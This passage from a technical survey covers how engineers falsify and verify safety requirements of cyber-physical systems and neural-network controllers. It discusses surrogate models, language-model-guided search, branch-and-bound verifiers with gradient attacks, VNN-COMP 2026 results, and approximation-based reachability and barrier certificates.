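
1. Fit a linear Koopman model to all the trajectories simulated so far.
2. Compute the model's reachable set, which is comparatively easy because the model is linear.
3. Encode the requirement and the reachable set as an optimisation problem with linear constraints, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, and solve it for the trajectory with the smallest margin.
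4. Simulate the original system with that trajectory's initial state and inputs. If the run violates the requirement, stop. Otherwise add the run to the data.

Each failed attempt gives the model new data from the region where its prediction was wrong and where accuracy matters most. On 16 of the 19 requirements in the 2022 falsification competition's benchmarks, the method needed fewer simulations on average than any entrant. It also reliably found violations of three requirements for which no entrant did so reliably.

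The third step takes the most computation. The variables restricted to 0 and 1 encode choices, such as the time at which an "eventually" condition comes true, and the solving time can grow exponentially with their number. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the margin with a weighted version that needs no such variables. It also weights the fit of the model to compensate for the model's inaccuracies. These changes reduced the computing time and the number of simulations.

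The 2021 Koopman paper measured its models' errors on simulations at no more than a few per cent, but left proven error bounds to future research. Without such a bound, a surrogate's reachable set can't be used to prove that the original system is safe. Falsification needs no bound because the fourth step tests every candidate on the original system, so a poor surrogate wastes simulations but can't produce a false witness.

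Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, fit a neural network instead. They simulate the system from random initial states with random inputs and train the network to predict the state directly from the initial state, the inputs and the elapsed time. They then use existing attack algorithms and network verifiers to find a network input whose predicted state is unsafe, and run the original system on it to check the violation. If the violation is spurious, they add a constraint that excludes it and search the network again without refitting it.

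Training the network takes a lot of computation, so the tool FlexiFal also offers a decision tree that predicts the margin from the inputs. Each branch of the tree gives a range for each input and a predicted margin for inputs in those ranges. FlexiFal draws new inputs from the ranges where the predicted margin is negative or closest to negative, and retrains the tree if none of them produces a violation.

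*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools with uniform random sampling, in ten trials of at most 1,500 simulations per requirement. On an easy limit on engine speed, the decision tree needed 64 simulations on average to find a violation, and random sampling needed 19. On a harder requirement that combines engine and vehicle speed, the tree needed 265 and random sampling 472. The tree has to collect data before it can help, so random sampling usually needs fewer simulations when violations are common.

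Surrogates can also supply gradients. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits differential equations to the data so that optimal-control methods can follow gradients toward the worst input.

### Language models as the optimiser

An ordinary optimiser receives only a list of numbers and a margin, so it can't use the fact that one of the numbers is a throttle setting and that more throttle makes the car faster. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead searched with a large language model, which can use such facts. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs. For each run it lists the margin, some output values and the time that determined the margin. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

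With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, the method ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 competition requirements. On six of them, the first simulation violated the requirement in all ten trials. The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations those trials took. FReaK is the Koopman tool, and its results come from the 2025 competition. The language model could use at most 100 simulations per trial, while the others could use 1,500.

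| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed at most 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| Fourth gear, once engaged, holds for 2.5 seconds | 3 (932) | 10 (2.4) | 0 |
| Levitating magnet settles near its target | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| Gap between the last two of five cars keeps reopening | 0 | 10 (176.7) | 5 (58.6) |
| Steam-condenser pressure stays within its limits | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

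The input names help. When the prompt listed the inputs only by number, a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten trials. When the prompt included the names and the requirement, the model succeeded in every trial, after 1.4 simulations on average.

Some of these requirements are easier to violate than Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest when they say that success on the first simulation would be nearly impossible for a purely numerical optimiser, which has no information yet. Four runs that hold the throttle and the brake at their extremes would include full throttle without braking, which breaks the speed limit. On another of the six requirements, gpt-5-nano found a violation on its first attempt even without any names, so knowledge of the physics can't explain that success. The language model did badly where the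 names gave little help. It violated the magnet requirement only once, while random sampling violated it in every trial.

Each iteration on the car benchmark took gpt-5-mini about 82 seconds, so the method is best suited to slow simulators. Larger models with more reasoning generally needed fewer simulations, and newer models may do better. Another entrant built on a language model, GLLMPro, also competed in 2026, using the full-sized GPT-5. It found a violation of the speed limit on its first simulation in all ten trials. On one of the requirements for the five cars, it found a violation in seven trials, after 251 simulations on average, while random sampling found one in all ten, after an average of 37.

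### What finding nothing means

If each random run has a probability p of violating the requirement, the probability that n independent runs all satisfy it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 299, this is just under 5 per cent. An engineer who sees no violation in 299 such runs can therefore state, at 95 per cent confidence, that the violation probability is at most 1 per cent.

That probability applies only to the distribution from which the runs were sampled. In the 2026 competition, ten trials of random sampling, with 1,500 simulations each, found no violation of the car's speed limit. Those 15,000 runs put the probability of a violation at no more than about 0.02 per cent for randomly chosen pedal settings, but this bound does not apply to a driver who might hold the throttle down.

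The calculation doesn't apply to an optimised search. An optimiser chooses each run based on earlier ones, so the runs are not independent. It could run 299 simulations around one local minimum and leave most of the initial set untested. An optimiser often finds rare violations that random sampling misses, but when it finds none, the number of simulations doesn't support any particular limit on the probability of a violation. Some searches begin with a random phase, which can be counted separately. One competition tool starts with 100 sampled points, and if these are independent and contain no violation, they support a limit of about 3 per cent. An engineer who wants the 1 per cent figure can let the optimiser finish and then draw 299 fresh random runs.

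A failed search can be weak evidence that a controller is safe, even when several tools agree. In 2026, every tool with results for the steam-condenser requirement failed to find a violation in all ten trials. A year earlier, on the same benchmarks, FReaK had found one in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not take part in 2026.

Part-X, an adaptive search method, divides the input space into regions, fits a statistical model of the margin in each and estimates limits on the share of inputs that violate the requirement. The published limits are not always believable. For a requirement that second gear, once engaged, holds for 2.5 seconds, Part-X found violations in all ten trials, but its upper limit at 95 per cent confidence was zero to the precision given. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation of the same requirement, which suggests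 that more than 1 per cent of inputs violate it. This is probably because the margin of gear requirements is flat. Part-X assumes that the margin is locally continuous, and its statistical model underestimates the chance of a violation in a region where every sample has the same value.

A search can also miss violations because its simulator leaves out some of the system's behaviour. The models that Kundu and colleagues test may switch from one mode to another at any time while a condition holds, but their simulator always switches as soon as the condition holds. Any violation it finds is real, but it will never find one that requires a later switch, however many simulations it runs.

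### Violations that exist only in the simulator

A simulator advances in small time steps and rounds its results, so a computed run differs slightly from the exact solution of the model's equations. The car that broke the speed limit of 120 exceeded it by about 0.2, so an error of 0.2 per cent in the computed speed would be enough to make a safe run look like a violation.

Reachability analysis can confirm whether a single simulated run violates the requirement. The tool starts from the run's initial state, with the inputs and disturbances fixed, and computes a set guaranteed to contain the true trajectory. If the whole set lies in the unsafe region at some moment, the model violates the requirement. If the set only overlaps the region's boundary, the run remains inconclusive. Because the set starts as a point, it usually stays much smaller than one computed from the whole initial set. CORA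 confirmed its violations on the double-pendulum and airplane benchmarks with this kind of check.

The falsification category uses an independent program to check the inputs that entrants submit, and some claimed violations fail this check. One tool evaluates signals only at discrete times and can misjudge a requirement that depends on the values in between. In another case, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The tool found valid inputs just under the limit, but the file format rounded the value to exactly 61.2, which the checker rejected. For two requirements on fuel control, Part-X reported violations in all ten trials, and the checker confirmed none of them.

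None of these checks can show that the equations describe the physical system. The fourth entrant in the neural-controller category, immrax, supports only controllers that act continuously, so it treats all the benchmark controllers as continuous, although most update their commands at fixed intervals. Its results are rigorous for the continuous loop, but a safe continuous loop can become unsafe when the controller holds each command for a tenth of a second. If a failure would do no damage, engineers can test a witness directly by putting the physical system in the same initial state, applying the same inputs and seeing whether it fails.

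## Using attacks as bounds in branch and bound

Searching for violations and proving safety both concern the smallest safety margin over the initial set. Let F(x) be the margin of the run that starts at x. The requirement holds everywhere if the minimum of F is positive. The value of F at any concrete input is an upper bound on that minimum, called a primal bound. Bound propagation gives a guaranteed lower bound. Branch and bound splits the problem into parts to narrow the gap between the bounds, and it can stop as soon as they show whether the minimum is positive.

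In the one-neuron loop x⁺ = x − ReLU(x)/2 on [−1, 1], with a limit of 0.7, interval arithmetic shows that the smallest margin is at least −0.3, and the run from x = 1 shows that it is at most 0.2. These bounds don't determine its sign, so the set needs to be split. If the limit is 0.45, the same run has a margin of −0.05, which refutes the requirement however loose the guaranteed bound is.

### The algorithm

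The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues explain for control engineers, first searches the whole input box for a violation (an attack). If neither the attack nor a guaranteed bound settles the question, it splits the box, discards every part whose margin has a positive lower bound, and attacks and splits the rest. It stops when an attack finds a violation, when no parts are left (which proves the requirement), or when time runs out.

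The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves an input in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, and returns any input that leaves the box to the nearest point inside. With the limit of 0.45, a start at x = 0.2 and a step size of 1, the initial margin is 0.35 and its slope is −1/2, so the first step goes to x = 0.7, where the margin is 0.1. The second step goes to 1.2, and the projection returns it to 1, where the margin is −0.05. On a larger network PGD often gets stuck in a local minimum, so α,β-CROWN starts it from many points at once. Repeating the attack inside the smaller parts also helps, because a violation can be easier to find in a small box.

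The proof depends more on how the algorithm splits. Cutting the longest edge of a box is simple but can waste the cut on a variable that hardly matters. Li and colleagues usually prefer to take the linear lower bound a·x + b, which bound propagation already computes, and cut the axis with the largest product of |aᵢ| and edge length. If one edge has length 2 and slope 0.1 and another has length 0.5 and slope 3, the products are 0.2 and 1.5, so the algorithm cuts the shorter edge.

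Cutting the input box works well for a controller with a few state variables, but not for an image with 3,072 input values. Verifiers for image networks usually split on a neuron instead. The neuron's input is negative in one subproblem and nonnegative in the other, so the ReLU is linear in each and needs no relaxation. In the one-neuron loop, a single split gives x⁺ = x for negative x and x⁺ = x/2 for the rest, which solves the problem exactly.

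*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) proves that neuron splitting always ends with a correct answer, because a network has finitely many neurons and a subproblem with every neuron fixed is linear. This guarantee has limited practical use because K neurons can produce 2ᴷ subproblems. Splitting the input box is not even guaranteed to end when the smallest margin is exactly zero, because the bounds approach zero without becoming positive and an attack may never land on the exact point where the margin is zero.

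### What a better attack changes

A good attack can save nearly all the work if the requirement is false. But if the requirement is true, the algorithm can't use the attack's result to discard any part, because it compares each part's guaranteed bound with zero, not with the primal bound. In the loop with a limit of 0.7, the proof needs the same number of cells whether or not the margin of 0.2 at x = 1 is known.

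The primal bound becomes more useful when an engineer wants the exact minimum. The algorithm can then discard any part whose guaranteed lower bound is no lower than the best value found, because that part can't contain a lower value. For the cell [0, 0.5], interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.2 on the margin. The attack found a margin of 0.2 at x = 1, so the algorithm can discard the cell. If a weaker attack had found only x = 0.8, where the margin is 0.3, the algorithm would have to keep the cell and split it.

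Li and colleagues use this version for model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. Gradient descent alone may return a poor local minimum without any sign that a better plan exists. Branch and bound also gives a lower bound on the cost of every possible plan. If the best plan found has a cost of 10.2 and the bound is 10, no other plan can reduce the cost by more than 0.2, so the engineer can stop searching.

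### Searching the most suspicious parts first

When the first attack fails, the order in which the algorithm examines the parts determines how soon it finds a violation. A simple implementation examines them in the order it created them. ABONN (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*) and Oliva (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead start with the parts that seem most likely to contain a counterexample.

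Both use the same score. For a part that the verifier has neither proved nor refuted, it is

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min,

where depth is the number of splits that led to the part, K is the number of neurons, p is the part's guaranteed bound, which is negative, and p_min is the lowest such bound. A very negative bound suggests a violation. So does a negative bound after many splits, because by then the relaxation has less slack to blame. The default is λ = 0.5, but the depth term is usually tiny. Twenty splits in a network of 6,244 neurons add less than 0.002 to the score, so in practice the bound mostly decides the order.

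Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect on a small network. The first split gives two parts with bounds of −1.8 and −2. Oliva splits the part at −2 first and finds a real counterexample in one of its halves after five bound computations in all, compared with seven for the simple order.

A purely greedy search could spend all its time in a part of the tree that looks bad only because its bound is loose. ABONN therefore adds a bonus to parts it has rarely visited. One version of Oliva uses simulated annealing, which often picks a branch at random early on and follows the score more strictly later. Zhang and colleagues compared this version and a greedy version of Oliva with three other verifiers on 690 problems. Each problem is to determine whether small changes to an image can change a network's classification. The problems cover two networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and three for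 small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each tool had 1,000 seconds per problem.

| Method | MNIST, solved of 178 | CIFAR-10, solved of 512 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound, simple order | 161 | 115 | 276 |
| α,β-CROWN | 131 | 176 | 307 |
| NeuralSAT | 153 | 190 | 343 |
| Oliva, greedy | 162 | 377 | 539 |
| Oliva, annealing | 152 | 358 | 510 |

The greedy version gains its speed on violated requirements, where it was typically about 2.5 times as fast as the simple order on one CIFAR-10 network and about three times as fast on another. On problems that ended in a proof, the two took about the same time. The largest speedup was 81-fold, on a problem that took the simple order around 1,000 seconds, but Oliva took about 50 times as long as the simple order on one MNIST problem. The risk of being too greedy seems modest, since annealing solved only 11 problems that the greedy version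 missed, while the greedy version solved 40 that annealing missed.

ABONN had similar results, solving 397 of 552 problems, compared with 230 for the simple order and 249 for α,β-CROWN. On an MNIST network it was faster only on violated requirements, but on a CIFAR-10 network it was also faster on proofs. This is surprising, because a proof has to verify every part regardless of the order, and the order can't change the number of parts if the choice of neuron to split depends only on the part itself. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that their search order led to better splitting choices, but they leave the question to future work.

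These comparisons probably overstate the advantage over the best tools. All the programs ran on an eight-core processor, whereas α,β-CROWN is built to bound tens of thousands of parts in parallel on a graphics processor. The simple-order baseline tests only the candidate inputs that the relaxation produces and doesn't run PGD, so comparing against it doesn't measure how much a better order adds after a strong attack has found the easy violations.

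### Turning a relaxed solution into a real input

PGD searches real inputs for one that violates the requirement. An older method, from Wu, Zeljić and colleagues' *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), starts from a violation that may not be real and tries to make it real. This violation is a solution of the relaxed problem. It assigns an input z and an output a to every neuron, but a need not equal ReLU(z). When z ranges over [−1, 1], for example, the relaxation allows z = 0 and a = 0.5, although ReLU(0) is 0.

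The method measures each neuron's error as the smaller of a and a − z, which is 0.5 in this example, and adds up the errors of all the neurons. If the sum is zero, every neuron obeys its ReLU, so the solution is a real counterexample. Minimising the sum directly is hard, so the algorithm, DeepSoI, fixes one of the two expressions for each neuron, which makes the sum linear and lets a standard solver minimise it. DeepSoI then switches the expression for one random neuron at a time. It always accepts a switch that lowers the sum and sometimes accepts one that raises it. After two rejections it stops, and the surrounding branch and bound splits on a neuron, usually the one whose switches have changed the sum most.

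With an hour per problem, the full method solved 730 of 990 problems. In a separate comparison with a fixed splitting rule, adding DeepSoI raised the number solved from 463 to 711. Using two threads, Wu and colleagues also compared two versions of their method, run in parallel, with ERAN, a leading verifier at the time. The pair solved 742 problems and ERAN solved 673, and the clear advantage was again on violated requirements. Wu and colleagues left out verifiers that run on graphics processors, including α,β-CROWN.

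### How the 2026 competition tools combine attack and proof

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks, mostly without a plant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 problem instances. α,β-CROWN came first, vibecheck second and the French tool PyRAT third. A small team wrote vibecheck in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. All three tools use branch and bound.

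The entrants arrange attack and proof differently. NNV, which finished fifth, first tests a fixed number of simulated inputs. If none is a counterexample, it computes reachable sets with increasingly precise methods until one succeeds or time runs out. Agate runs an attack and branch and bound in parallel. It came last, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs PGD and then two kinds of bound propagation, and never splits. It finished ninth, ahead of four other tools, without using a graphics processor.

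ACT also uses sampled inputs to check the verifier for bugs. A guaranteed bound must contain every real output, so a sampled output outside it means the verifier is wrong. This check takes little compute and can catch an error that would otherwise lead to a false proof.

SobolBox, in twelfth place, shows that an attack alone cannot prove a requirement holds. It samples inputs evenly across the box, improves the most extreme ones with an optimiser, and may report that a requirement holds if the outputs it has found stay within the limit. Its developer calls these reports high-confidence but unsound. Such guesses are risky because a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

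When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. Until this year they allowed a small numerical tolerance in the check, which could make both answers correct. In the one-neuron loop, x⁺ is at most 0.5 for every x in the box, but with a tolerance on the input, a tool could submit x = 1.00005, just outside the box, where x⁺ is 0.500025. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof. The organisers compute that output in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so whether a counterexample very close to the limit is valid may still depend on the software that runs the network.

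The placings don't show how often a quick attack would be enough in practice, because some designers filter their benchmarks. For one benchmark of image networks, they removed every problem that PGD could refute with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each. For another, they kept about 18 per cent of problems with known counterexamples, to catch tools that claim false proofs.

### Attacking the whole closed loop

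To attack a closed loop, an engineer can join N copies of the controller and the plant into one function. The function takes the initial state and any disturbances and returns the smallest margin along the run. If the plant model is differentiable, PGD can use gradients computed back through all N steps. An input with a negative margin is a witness if it passes a check for numerical error, because the run starts in the initial set and follows the real update rule at every step.

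The proof often goes step by step, from one computed box to the next, instead of working on this long function. Attacking each step separately is also easier, because the gradient passes through only one copy of the loop, but a bad point found in one of these boxes may be unreachable.

Suppose that x must be at most 0.4 after two steps of the one-neuron loop. Interval arithmetic encloses the states after one step in [−1.5, 1]. An attack on the second step alone finds x = 1 in this interval, which leads to 0.5 and seems to break the limit. But the loop could only reach 1 after one step by starting from 2, which is outside the initial set. Rerunning the second step won't reveal this error, because the network and the plant do turn 1 into 0.5. An attack on the whole run finds that the worst start is x = 1, which leads to 0.5 and then to 0.25, within the limit.

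A spurious point like this shows where the intermediate box is too large. The engineer can search for an initial state whose run passes through or near the point. If that search fails, the point may still be reachable, and only a tighter bound can rule it out. Here, linear bounds with a slope of 1 show that x is at most 0.5 after the first step and 0.25 after the second, which excludes the point and proves the requirement. In larger systems, splitting the initial set can also exclude spurious points. The closed-loop tool CROWN-Reach, an entrant described by Sasaki and colleagues, splits the state space by branch and bound for this purpose.

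Some properties can be proved from a single step, without a chain of boxes. To show that a loop settles at a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and shrinks at every step. Li and colleagues check that V falls by at least a fixed fraction, and that the next state stays inside a chosen box, for every state in the box where V is below a threshold ρ. Since the condition covers all those states, whether or not a particular run visits them, any violation an attack finds there is real. But the violation only rules out that choice of V and ρ. The controller may still be stable, and another V may prove it.

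The threshold ρ has to be part of the condition that the verifier checks, because α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets and the region where V is below ρ is usually curved. Li and colleagues therefore use it to prove that each state in the box either has V at or above ρ or meets the two conditions. Without the first alternative, the attack could return a state in a corner of the box where V rises, even though the proof doesn't need to cover that corner. VNN-COMP includes 80 similar problems for a quadrotor with six state variables. They model the plant as a small ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's dynamics, so a proof covers the approximation and not the original equations.

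Both kinds of bound can also help train V and the controller. Counterexample-guided synthesis adds the inputs that an attack finds to the training data. Certified training adjusts the networks to raise the guaranteed lower bound, which is possible because the bound is differentiable. On a two-dimensional quadrotor, Li and colleagues report that certified training produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Training on counterexamples improves the margin at the inputs the attack has found, but it does not directly reduce the slack in the relaxation, which the verifier still has to overcome.

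## Fitting an approximation to samples and then proving its error

A verifier can compare a guaranteed bound with values found by attacks, but samples can also help construct the bound itself. An engineer fits a simple function to sampled values, and a sound procedure then either computes a bound on the function's error over the whole set or rejects the function. The final claim relies only on this error bound, so it holds however the engineer drew the samples.

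In the one-neuron loop x⁺ = x − π(x), with π(x) = ReLU(x)/2 and x in [−1, 1], the line x/2 fits π perfectly on the samples if they all come from positive states. Treating the line as exact would give a range of [−0.5, 0.5] for x⁺, which is wrong because a run from −1 stays at −1. The line's worst error is 0.5, at x = −1. Allowing for that error in both directions gives [−1, 1], which is sound but has the same upper end as interval arithmetic. A better line, fitted to samples at −1, 0 and 1, is x/4 + 1/6. Its worst error is 1/6, which gives a range of about [−1.08, 0.75].

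The worst error is easy to find here because the difference between π and the line is linear on each side of zero, so the error must be largest at −1, 0 or 1. For a real network, finding the worst error usually takes far more computation than the fit.

### A polynomial in place of the controller

In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) replace the network at each control step with a quadratic polynomial that has to be accurate only on the current set of states. They sample states from that set, run the network on them and fit the polynomial by least squares. A penalty keeps the coefficients small, because large ones make the error harder to bound.

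Computing the largest gap between a ReLU network and a polynomial directly is too hard for existing solvers, even when the network is tiny. Dutta and colleagues therefore do it in two stages:

1. They approximate the polynomial by linear pieces. The algorithm picks a point, takes the tangent there and enlarges a box around the point for as long as interval arithmetic proves that the tangent stays within a tolerance ε of the polynomial. It repeats this until the boxes cover the set.
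2. They bound the gap between the linear pieces and the network. Both are piecewise linear, so an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some variables restricted to 0 and 1 can describe them exactly. Their tool Sherlock solves it by alternating between gradient search, which finds large gaps quickly, and a solver, which either finds a larger one or proves that none exists beyond a small margin.

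The total error is at most ε plus the gap. The polynomial and its error interval form a Taylor model, which the reachability tool Flow* can propagate through the plant's equations while keeping track of how the command depends on the state.

One benchmark, Tora, has a rotating mass, four state variables and a controller with 300 neurons. On a starting box with sides of 0.1, the fitted polynomial is almost linear, with coefficients of 1.01, 0.54, −0.69 and −2.1, and its proven error is 0.0178. The linear part varies by 0.43 over the box, so a plain interval for the command would have to be about that wide. The polynomial leaves an uncertainty of only 0.036. In a test with a smaller starting box, passing plain intervals from Sherlock to Flow* failed after two control steps, while the polynomial method completed all 20.

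The interval approach failed on all ten main benchmarks. The polynomial method took between 6.5 and 57.4 seconds on nine of them and 1,081 seconds on the other. Fitting took at most 2.7 per cent of the time, while Sherlock's error computation took up to 93 per cent, on a controller with 500 neurons. Dutta and colleagues expect difficulties with large initial sets, where a quadratic fits poorly, and with trajectories that move apart, because the plant then amplifies even a small error.

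### A grid in place of the optimiser

Sherlock's exact encoding relies on ReLU. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, need only a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. They use a Bernstein polynomial, which takes its coefficients directly from the network's values on an even grid. For one variable on [0, 1] and degree d, it is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to d,

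where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. A classical theorem bounds the error in terms of L and d, but loosely. For a tighter bound, ReachNN divides the box into cells, measures the error at the centre of each one and adds L times the cell's diagonal to the largest. The addition is enough because the network and the polynomial can each change by at most L times half the diagonal between the centre and any other point in the cell. Huang and colleagues call this a sampling-based bound, but it involves no probability, because the cells cover the whole box.

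For the controller of the one-neuron loop, L is 1/2 and the polynomial of degree 2 is (x + 1)²/8. Its true maximum error is 0.125, at x = 0. The theorem gives an upper bound of 0.354 on this error. The bound is 0.201 with ten cells and 0.133 with a hundred.

ReachNN works on controllers that mix ReLU and tanh, which the rival tools in the comparison could not analyse. It took 589 seconds to prove that a loop with one such controller reaches its goal. But this generality makes it slower. On the ReLU version of the same benchmark, ReachNN took 3,184 seconds and the method of Dutta and colleagues took 41. On a four-variable benchmark with a sigmoid controller, ReachNN ran for nine hours without finding a proof, while Verisig, a tool specialised in sigmoid and tanh networks, found one in 34 seconds.

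### A good fit with a large error bound

On another benchmark, Huang and colleagues compared the polynomial with a ReLU controller at many sampled states and found differences of around 10⁻¹². They proved a bound of 0.009, nearly all of which was the allowance, capped at 0.01, for the gaps between grid points. The network is probably linear on that small box, so an analysis that tracked the sign of each neuron's input might have proved an error of zero.

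The true error can also be large where the samples show none. Three ReLU neurons can produce a spike of height 1 and width 0.001. A thousand random samples from [0, 1] all miss the spike 37 per cent of the time, and the polynomial then appears very accurate. A sound procedure must still report an error of nearly 1, which may make the reachable set too wide to prove anything.

ReachNN has trouble with any network whose Lipschitz constant is large, whether or not it has such spikes. Huang and colleagues tried it on a controller for a pendulum on a cart, with a computed constant of 874.5, and the error bound became useless by the tenth of 25 steps. The starting box is 0.05 wide along each of its four axes, and keeping the allowance for gaps to 0.1 on that box would take 875 cells per axis, or nearly 600 billion in total. The researchers then trained a second network to imitate the first, with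 a penalty on the constant, which fell to 14.7. The same allowance then needs only 15 cells per axis, or about 51,000 in total, and the reachable sets became much tighter. Any proof now covers only the second network, so the engineer has to install that one.

### Lines for unfamiliar activation functions

Experts have derived by hand the linear upper and lower bounds that bound propagation uses for ReLU, sigmoid and a few other activation functions. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) generates these bounds automatically from the function's definition.

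The LinSyn paper illustrates the method with an upper line for the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), on [−1, 3.5]. LinSyn evaluates the function at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75, and a linear program finds the line with the least area under it that stays on or above those four values. That line is 0.204x + 0.511. (The paper prints 0.104x + 0.649, but that line passes below the sample at 1.5.) Between the samples, the line falls below the curve by up to 0.016, near x = 0.91. A local optimiser estimates this gap, and LinSyn raises the line by that estimate plus about a millionth.

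LinSyn then checks the line with dReal, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a set of mathematical constraints has a solution). dReal looks for a point where the curve is above the line by splitting the range and applying interval arithmetic to each part. If dReal cannot rule out such a point, LinSyn raises the line by another millionth and checks again.

The alternative is to break a complicated function into simple operations, as the tool auto_LiRPA did in the comparison. Swish, for example, is x times sigmoid(x), and bounding the two factors separately ignores that both depend on the same x. The table gives the share of test inputs for which each method proved that small changes cannot alter the network's classification. The last row is for a network that classifies film reviews.

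| Network | auto_LiRPA, proved | Seconds | LinSyn, proved | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 15 | 76% | 796 |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 359 | 72% | 814 |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 69 | 35% | 1,077 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 1,217 | 31% | 1,163 |
| Reviews, sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 37 | 91% | 1,074 |

The last row supports this explanation. That network multiplies functions of two separate variables, so breaking the product up loses little. LinSyn took 29 times as long on it and gave a slightly worse result. LinSyn typically computes one pair of lines in less than a hundredth of a second, but each CIFAR-10 network needs thousands of pairs.

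### Choosing a line with sampled ranges

The best line also depends on the range of inputs the neuron receives. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses two estimates of that range. The estimate from sampled inputs determines where the line should be tight, and the guaranteed estimate determines whether the line is valid.

Suppose a sigmoid neuron has a guaranteed range of [−2, 4], but the sampled inputs all fall within [−1, 2]. The tangent at 4 is a valid upper line, but its height at x = 0 is 0.91, while the sigmoid's is 0.5. The tangent at 2 has a height of 0.67 at x = 0 and also stays above the sigmoid on all of [−2, 4], so DualApp can use it. This line is looser near 4, but none of the sampled inputs were there. If the tangent at 2 had crossed the curve inside the guaranteed range, DualApp would have used the tangent that passes through the curve at the lower end of that range.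 In two cases the paper prints the sampled lower end instead, which can make the line invalid and is presumably a misprint. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampled ranges without guaranteed ones, so its bounds hold only with a stated probability.

DualApp's headline result is a certified perturbation up to 71 per cent larger than a rival's. A certified perturbation is the largest change to an image that provably leaves the classification intact. The 71 per cent gain is over the weakest of four rival tools. Against the best rival on each of 17 sigmoid networks, the median gain was about 2 per cent. The exceptions were a gain of 19 per cent on one eight-layer network and a loss of 3 per cent to NeWise on another. NeWise's lines are provably the tightest for networks in which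 every output rises or falls steadily with each input. DualApp took between 3 and 42 times as long as its rivals, though never more than 44 seconds on these networks.

Random sampling stopped helping after about 1,000 inputs. Taking one gradient step for each neuron found wider ranges and led to larger certified perturbations on all 16 networks in a separate comparison, but took longer.

### Certificates suggested by trajectories

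A barrier function B, like a Lyapunov function, allows a proof without reachable sets. B is at most zero on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set, and it decreases along the motion wherever it equals zero. A trajectory that starts where B is at most zero cannot cross to where B is positive, so the proof covers unlimited time, though finding B is the hard part.

Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, use simulations to look for a quadratic function W that is positive and decreases along the recorded trajectories. Each recorded state puts linear constraints on W's coefficients, so a linear program can find a candidate. dReal then searches the whole domain outside the initial set for a state where W does not decrease. If it finds one, the algorithm simulates a run from that state, adds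 the run to the data and solves the linear program again.

A damped spring shows how a counterexample adds a constraint on the candidate. Its position x changes at the rate v, and its velocity v changes at the rate −x − v. The candidate x² + v² changes at the rate −2v², so it falls at every recorded state in which the spring is moving. A solver would return the state x = 1, v = 0 as a counterexample, because the rate there is zero. For a general candidate ax² + bxv + cv², the rate at that state is −b, so the new constraint is b > 0. The candidate x² + xv + v² satisfies it and falls everywhere except at x = v = 0.

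A level ℓ turns W into the barrier W − ℓ. If x and v both start between −0.5 and 0.5, W starts at no more than 0.75. Reaching x = 1.2 would require W to be at least 1.08. Any level between these two values, such as 0.9, proves that the spring never reaches x = 1.2. For a larger system, Tuncali and colleagues find the level by binary search and use dReal to check that the region where W ≤ ℓ contains the initial set and avoids the unsafe set.

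They applied the method to a car that follows a path under the control of a network with tanh neurons, and report that it handles up to 1,000 neurons. The simulations ran in MATLAB, which may compute tanh slightly differently from dReal. This difference can't invalidate the proof, because the simulations only suggest candidates. However, the proof assumes that the car's own software matches the functions given to dReal. The algorithm can also end without an answer. The car may still be safe even if no quadratic function satisfies the constraints.

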